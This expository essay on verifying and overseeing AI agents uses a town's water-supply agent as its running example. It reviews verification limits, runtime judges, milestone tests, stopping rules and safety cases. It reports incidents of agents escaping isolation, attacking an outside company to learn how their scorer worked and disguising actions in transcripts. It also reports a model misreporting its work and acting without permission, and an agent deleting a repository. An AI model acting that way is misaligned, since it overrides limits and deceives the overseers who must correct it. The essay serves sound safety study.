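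Later work has produced parts of the proposal, but *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned world models that people can analyse formally as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites some encouraging results, including models learned with a measured error and training methods that guarantee each change to an agent's policy is a safe improvement. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to use. Even if the town's rain forecast were perfect, a reservoir gauge stuck at 60% would still put it at risk. Besides sensors, errors can come from the system's memory, the way it evaluates results or the controls it operates.

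### Why no checker works for every program

A proof of the second claim would save the council from checking each plan. Several researchers have argued that such a proof is impossible, often using a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

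Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a program built to defeat its checker. Suppose a company sells a checker that can supposedly tell whether any program will ever shut off the hillside. Someone then writes a program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on its own code.
2. If the checker answers "never", it shuts off the hillside.
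3. If the checker answers "it will", it leaves the valves open forever.

Both answers are wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For instance, a program that only prints the date will clearly never shut off the hillside. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes.

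The theorem also does not apply to finite systems, where every possible input can in principle be checked. A network whose input is *L* bits long has 2*ᴸ* possible inputs. That means about a million checks for 20 bits, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, which is more than any computer could finish.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the claim to finite hardware does not help. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. But this result applies to a check that must cover finite machines of every size, and the town has one control computer with a known amount of memory.

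Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI systems that do the checking. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve. No system can be all three. The proof again uses a program that refers to the checker. An accurate system has to answer "don't know" about this program, but people who assume the system is accurate can prove the answer from that assumption.

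The result extends to planning. For every accurate and trusted system, there is a planning problem that it cannot settle, even though a short proof shows that no plan will reach the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan say this is a worst case, and such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A plan for buying water doesn't refer to its own checker, so their construction gives no reason to expect trouble checking it.

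### Sound, complete and fast

For a real agent on a finite computer, the practical problem is how long a check takes. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no check of an AI system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, meaning that it never passes a misaligned system.
- It is complete, meaning that it never rejects an aligned one.
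- It is tractable, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

A verification method can be any two of sound, complete and fast. A solver that works through every case in a network can be sound and complete, but it may take exponentially long. A method that calculates cautious limits on a network's output can be sound and fast, but it will fail to approve some good networks. A method that passes every system is complete and fast, but not sound.

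Agarwal gives two arguments, the first about computation. Finding an input that makes a neural network break a simple rule is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but probably not always quick to find. If they aren't always quick to find, no fast check can be right about every network.

The second argument is about evidence, and Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has a single setting *θ* between 0 and 1. Given a number *x* between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if *x* is greater than *θ* and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so *θ* must be at most 0.05. A system with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when *x* is between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries only other inputs can't tell the two systems apart.

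Agarwal then calculates how many aligned systems a sound tester must reject after *n* queries:

1. The queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 intervals, so at least one interval is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider.
2. Put the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that interval.
3. All systems with *θ* inside the interval give the same answers to the queries, but those below the boundary are aligned and those above it are not.
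4. A sound tester has to reject them all, including aligned systems that cover a range of at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)).

With nine evenly spaced queries, the gap is 0.05. If the boundary is also at 0.05, the tester rejects every aligned system with *θ* above 0.

This bound depends on step 2, which places the boundary only after the tester has chosen the queries. A tester who knows in advance that the boundary is 0.05 needs only one query, at *x* = 0.05. If the output is 1, then *θ* is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the tester rejects the system, which is a mistake only when *θ* is exactly 0.05. A tester who doesn't know the boundary can still halve the remaining range with each query by choosing it according to the last answer. Ten such queries leave a gap of at most 1/1,024, while Agarwal's bound for ten queries is 1/22.

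The argument also assumes that the tester can only try inputs, but Agarwal defines the check as receiving the system itself. The check can therefore read the value of *θ* directly, which makes it sound, complete and fast.

Reading the billions of settings in a large network would not reveal its behaviour so easily, but that is because of the difficulty described in the first argument. That argument is enough to show that no check can have all three properties for every network. The second argument adds a limit only for people who cannot look inside the system, such as a council that rents its agent through a supplier's website.

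### What a cautious check misses

A check can be sound and fast but incomplete. Suppose a network calculates *x* − *x* + 0.7, where *x* is between 0.5 and 1, and must output at least 0.5. The true output is always 0.7. Interval bound propagation, a common method, tracks only the range of possible values at each step. It treats the two copies of *x* as if they could differ, so it puts *x* − *x* between −0.5 and 0.5 and the output between 0.2 and 1.2. That range includes values below 0.5, so the method can't approve the network.

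Agarwal tried this method on a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method could verify this for an area covering 49% of the region, but not for 64% or more. The result is ambiguous, although Agarwal presents it as confirming the theory. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the region, in which case verification should have failed. Solvers that check every case are practical for networks of moderate size, and one could probably have shown whether it does.

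### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour. According to Yao, making it safe would require examples that cover every rule, which nobody could produce without that list. But the council does not need such a list to check three limits. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they cannot define correct behaviour for the part that recognizes objects.

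Yao also offers five mathematical arguments. One of them, which is sound, concerns how long checking takes. It turns a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for all 2*ᵐ* combinations of answers. Checking whether such a policy is perfectly safe is therefore as hard as checking the formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

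Yao then claims that, for any sufficiently complex system, checking is just as hard when people accept a failure rate of one in a billion. The proof does not support this, because it works only for failure rates below 1/2*ᵐ*. That limit falls below one in a billion once *m* reaches 30, so the proof does not cover Yao's rate for more complex systems. With 29 variables or fewer, a computer can try all the combinations, of which there are at most 537 million.

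Another argument, that safe systems are too rare for training to find, rests on a faulty proof. The proof concludes that the safe settings of a network take up no volume among all its possible settings, because it claims that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network that is safe by some margin. In Agarwal's example, changing *θ* from 0.04 to 0.041 leaves the system aligned. Yao's own experiment is also evidence that safe policies take up some volume. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 0.372%, or about 186, met a safety limit of 1%, whereas a random search would be expected to find none if safe policies took up no volume. A further theorem is meant to extend the result from perfect safety to small failure rates, but it wrongly assumes that fewer policies would meet a looser limit, when in fact more would.

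Yao also describes a policy with a hidden trigger for catastrophic behaviour that depends on a secret code. About half of all inputs set off this trigger, so ten random tests would find it 99.9% of the time. Someone could make a trigger much rarer, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite evidence that finding one can be as hard as breaking a code. This difficulty is a serious problem if the council buys an opaque network from a supplier it doesn't trust. Building a safe system may still be possible, and Yao lists systems that are safe by construction as one way forward.

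### Checking each plan instead of the agent

Melo and colleagues describe a way to avoid proving anything about the agent's network except that it always finishes its calculation. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before it takes effect. If the output fails the check, the system replaces it with a default that passes. The combined system's final output therefore always passes the check, whatever the network produces. Dalrymple and colleagues also include this kind of check in their proposal.

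For the water supply, the judge could be placed between the agent and the valves. The judge would need the world model to predict what each command does, so any error in the model would affect it as well. It would also need an approved default for every situation. In a severe enough drought, every valve setting might break one of the limits, so the council would have to decide beforehand which limit may be broken. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge's standard the main practical difficulty.

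A sound and fast judge will reject some good plans. Engineers can review those by hand when there is time, but in an emergency the town would have to use the default, even if the agent had found a better plan.

The judge's rule also has to be stricter than the council's. If the judge enforced only the 20% limit, the reservoir could end the summer at 22%, and one severe winter would then take it down to 15%. So the judge has to keep the reservoir at 27% or more at the end of every summer, as the proof for the costlier plan requires.

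## Watching the plan run and deciding whether to continue

A program that checks every valve command can block a bad one, but only if its world model predicts the result correctly. The council will learn how accurate that model is by watching what happens, so it approves the plan one stage at a time and compares each stage's results with the agent's predictions before approving the next.

### Predictions written down beforehand

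Before each stage, the agent states what it expects to happen, and the town clerk dates and files the predictions so that nobody can change them later to fit the result. A useful milestone comes early, can be measured by someone other than the agent, and would probably be missed if the plan were wrong. "The agent delivers twelve monthly reports" is easy to measure, but the agent would meet that milestone under almost any plan.

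Suppose the agent gives each of these milestones a 90% chance:

| Milestone | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first 20 repairs cost less than £4 million | Year 1 | Met |
| The repairs save a million litres a day | Year 2 | Missed |
| Households use 2% less water after two rises in bills | Year 2 | Met |
| No connection falls below 50 litres per resident | Year 3 | Met |
| A trial borehole yields 500,000 litres a day for three months | Year 4 | Missed |

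At the start, the council's engineer recorded a rival hypothesis, that each milestone had only a 50% chance of being met. If the agent was right, the probability of meeting these three and missing these two was 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729. If the engineer was right, it was 0.5⁵ = 0.03125. The second figure is about 4.3 times the first, so the evidence favours the rival hypothesis by that ratio.

| Milestones missed | Hypothesis the evidence favours |
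|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's, by 18.9 to 1 |
| 1 | The agent's, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | The engineer's, by 4.3 to 1 |
| 3 | The engineer's, by 38.6 to 1 |

The council still has to combine these ratios with what it thought before. If it was 80% confident in the agent's figure and 20% confident in the engineer's, it should now be 48% confident in the agent's. An agent can also miss milestones through bad luck. If it really has a 90% chance of meeting each milestone, it will miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time, compared with 81% of the time if the chance is 50%. Holding a review after two misses would therefore catch most overconfident agents and few good ones.

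The calculation assumes that the milestones succeed or fail independently. If one wet winter delayed the digging for both the mains and the borehole, the two misses count for little more than one. The engineer also has to name the rival hypothesis before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could assign a 100% chance of success to the three milestones that were met and 0% to the two that were missed, and claim odds of 137 to 1.

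The council should also look at which milestones the agent missed. Both were forecasts of how much water something would supply or save. The agent did the work it had promised and kept every connection above 50 litres. The misses are a reason to distrust its world model, but not evidence that it ignores its plan. The council could let it carry on mending pipes and postpone the borehole until someone explains the poor yield.

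### Harms that come late or all at once

Milestones don't help against a harm that gives no early sign. Suppose the town connects the borehole, and the rival hypothesis is that it will draw solvent into the taps in the ninth year. Both hypotheses predict clean water until then, so eight years of clean tests would leave the council as uncertain as it was at the start. Likewise, if an agent will keep the limits only until the first severe drought, its compliance before then won't reveal this. If the danger is a pressure surge that bursts the trunk main, the council won't miss a milestone until the main has already burst.

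The engineer can sometimes find an earlier event whose probability differs between the hypotheses. For example, solvent on its way to the borehole would first pass a monitoring well beside the factory. If the chance of solvent in the well by the seventh year is 80% under the rival hypothesis and 2% under the agent's, a clean sample that year is 4.9 times as likely under the agent's hypothesis (0.98 against 0.2). But an agent that is waiting for an opportunity may give no earlier sign, so the council also has to limit how much damage the agent could do.

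### Reversible steps and stopping rules

Starting with the steps that are easiest to undo can limit the damage. The council can stop buying water next year, and it can reverse a rise in bills, but solvent that has spread through the groundwater may stay there for decades. If a permanent borehole costs £3 million and has a 20% chance of being useless, a £200,000 trial borehole that would reveal this avoids an average loss of £600,000.

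*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI handled failures in a model built for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

The council also needs to decide in advance what will make it stop the plan. A good stopping rule names a measurable trigger, a deadline, the person who acts, and what happens if nobody can decide. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, so anyone who wants to continue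 has to make the case for it.

Such a rule does not guarantee a quick stop. In September 2026 a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. The council should rehearse its own rule to find out how long a stop takes. Because it can't just switch the water off, stopping the agent has to mean handing the valves to staff who still know how to run them.

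### What oversight of a running agent catches

The water agent makes thousands of decisions a month, and the engineer has time to examine perhaps twenty. Some decisions look harmless but change what the results mean. If the agent leaves three faulty hillside meters out of its monthly report, that may be sensible, but it could also hide a shortage.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can pick out decisions like this from records of software work. One of their three tests used 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitoring model saw only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should check. In another, they changed five documented behaviours of a program in ways its existing tests did not detect, and the model had to find the changes.

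They also built a tool that sorts the record into behaviours before the monitor reads it, linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. The tool follows fixed rules and uses no language model. With it, the average score for identifying the right decision in sessions with real objections rose from 0.42 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Seven of the eight monitors improved, and the best reached 0.52. Monitors like these can help the engineer choose what to examine, but they are far from good enough to replace her. These scores may also overstate their ability, because the test includes only decisions that a user eventually noticed.

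A second model can also review the work before anyone accepts it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing checks for seven coding models. On their own, the agents ran a recognizable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing rounds. Telling them to check their work helped a little on average, but one agent deleted a working repository while preparing an extra test and failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

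A separate critic that started afresh and could run its own checks did better. It raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark, at 13% to 25% more cost, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on another, at most 4% more. Sending finished work back to the same agent with a rejection cost about 50% to 75% more and usually gained less. These figures measure whether the critic helped honest agents succeed, so they don't show how often it would catch an agent that was hiding something.

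Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people get worse at oversight as they do more of it. An agent that keeps asking for permission produces approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. If the water agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 is bad, the engineer will see a bad request only about once every 50 days. Meanwhile, she gets less practice at running the supply herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared to take over when she is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could train future agents badly.

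Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, much of which concerns tasks such as essay writing rather than the supervision of agents. Their remedies are easy enough to adopt anyway. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, adding deliberate friction to important decisions and preserving people's skills. The town could have its staff run the supply by hand for one week every three months. For important decisions, the engineer could write down what she would do before she sees the agent's proposal, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already read.

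### Agents that left their assigned scope

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

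Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so an overseer who asked them whether it was within scope might have received the right answer and still not prevented it.

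The investigators could say this much because the agents had written down their reasoning, though such text may not be faithful. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data did not capture all the activity, and it was partly false because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The council should therefore store the water agent's logs where the agent cannot alter them.

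OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is promising, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a new incident.

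Detecting what agents did does not explain why they did it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. If the water agent breaks a limit, the council will have to decide whether to keep using it long before such an investigation ends.

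### From five claims to one decision

The council's confidence that the plan serves people's stated preferences depends on five claims, ranging from the claim that people stated those preferences correctly to the claim that the agent will keep to its plan in new conditions. If the council is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

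The claims may well be related, since a drought worse than any on record could upset both the forecasts and the agent's behaviour. But the council can calculate a minimum joint confidence without knowing how they are related. Each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false. At worst, no two would be false together, so the chances would add up to 25% and the joint confidence would be 75%. At best, all five would be false together or not at all, and the joint confidence would be 95%. To be at least 95% sure of all five however they are related, the council would need to be 99% sure of each.

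Real estimates are likely to be less even:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| People stated their preferences rightly | 95% |
| The agent follows the plan it shows | 80% |
| Its predictions are right | 70% |
| The predicted results satisfy the preferences | 99% |
| The agent will keep to this in new conditions | 75% |

The probability that all the claims are true is now about 40% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 19% to 70% if they are not. Proving the fourth claim would raise the 40% by less than half a percentage point, while raising confidence in the predictions from 70% to 85% would raise it to 48%. The council should therefore pay for rainfall and pumping tests before a better proof.

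A joint confidence of 77% does not mean that there is a 23% chance of dry taps. It means there is a 23% chance that at least one claim is false, and the town might still be lucky. Treating every such case as a failure gives the council a cautious rule. If success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, compared with having staff run the supply, it should continue when its confidence *p* satisfies:

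*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

When the possible loss is no bigger than the gain, as it might be for mending pipes, 50% is enough. When the loss is three times the gain, the council needs 75%, and when it is ten times the gain, about 91%. At 77%, the council could justify the next repairs but not a borehole that might spoil the groundwater.

### Safety cases

The five percentages are only as reliable as the reasons behind them, so someone has to write those reasons down in a form others can challenge. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

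The main claim in the town's safety case might be that the agent can safely run the supply for the next two years, with staff ready to take over. The five claims would support it, each backed by evidence. For instance, the evidence for the second claim might be the test in which the engineer changed the plan and watched whether the agent's actions changed. The council would also need an argument that the five claims are enough. They do not cover the villages downstream or a burglar who reaches the control room.

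In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI systems hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents:

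- reviews of the training data, by people as well as by AI agents;
- thresholds for blocking a run if the model recognizes too often that it is being tested;
- transcripts that nobody can alter;
- alerts that reach a person on call and pause the run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes further items on the list, such as written dissents and approval by senior leaders. But he doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. His criticism is fair, because a developer could complete every item without showing that together they make the run safe.

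On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Mint adds that OpenAI had to balance persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorized actions. The company hopes to train later models from the same base, so its decision was closer to sending a plan back for changes than to abandoning it.

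The decision shows that test results can stop a release even when a company has a commercial reason to go ahead. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard for passing and judged the result.

### Who checks the checkers

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Outsiders can still find problems that a company's own reviewers miss. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

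In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Under the terms described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen, but that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

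Assessors who need a company's invitation have a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues, who took free computing credits from OpenAI but no payment, say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A public body with legal powers to inspect would not depend on invitations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to help establish best practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

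The town is in a better position, because it can require access in its contract with the supplier. It should pay the assessor itself, give them the original logs and let them publish without the supplier's consent. The council can then test the assessor with planted faults, as it tested the people who reviewed the plan. If two assessors each miss 20% of the faults and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. To keep their mistakes independent, the two should not rely on the same language model to read the logs.
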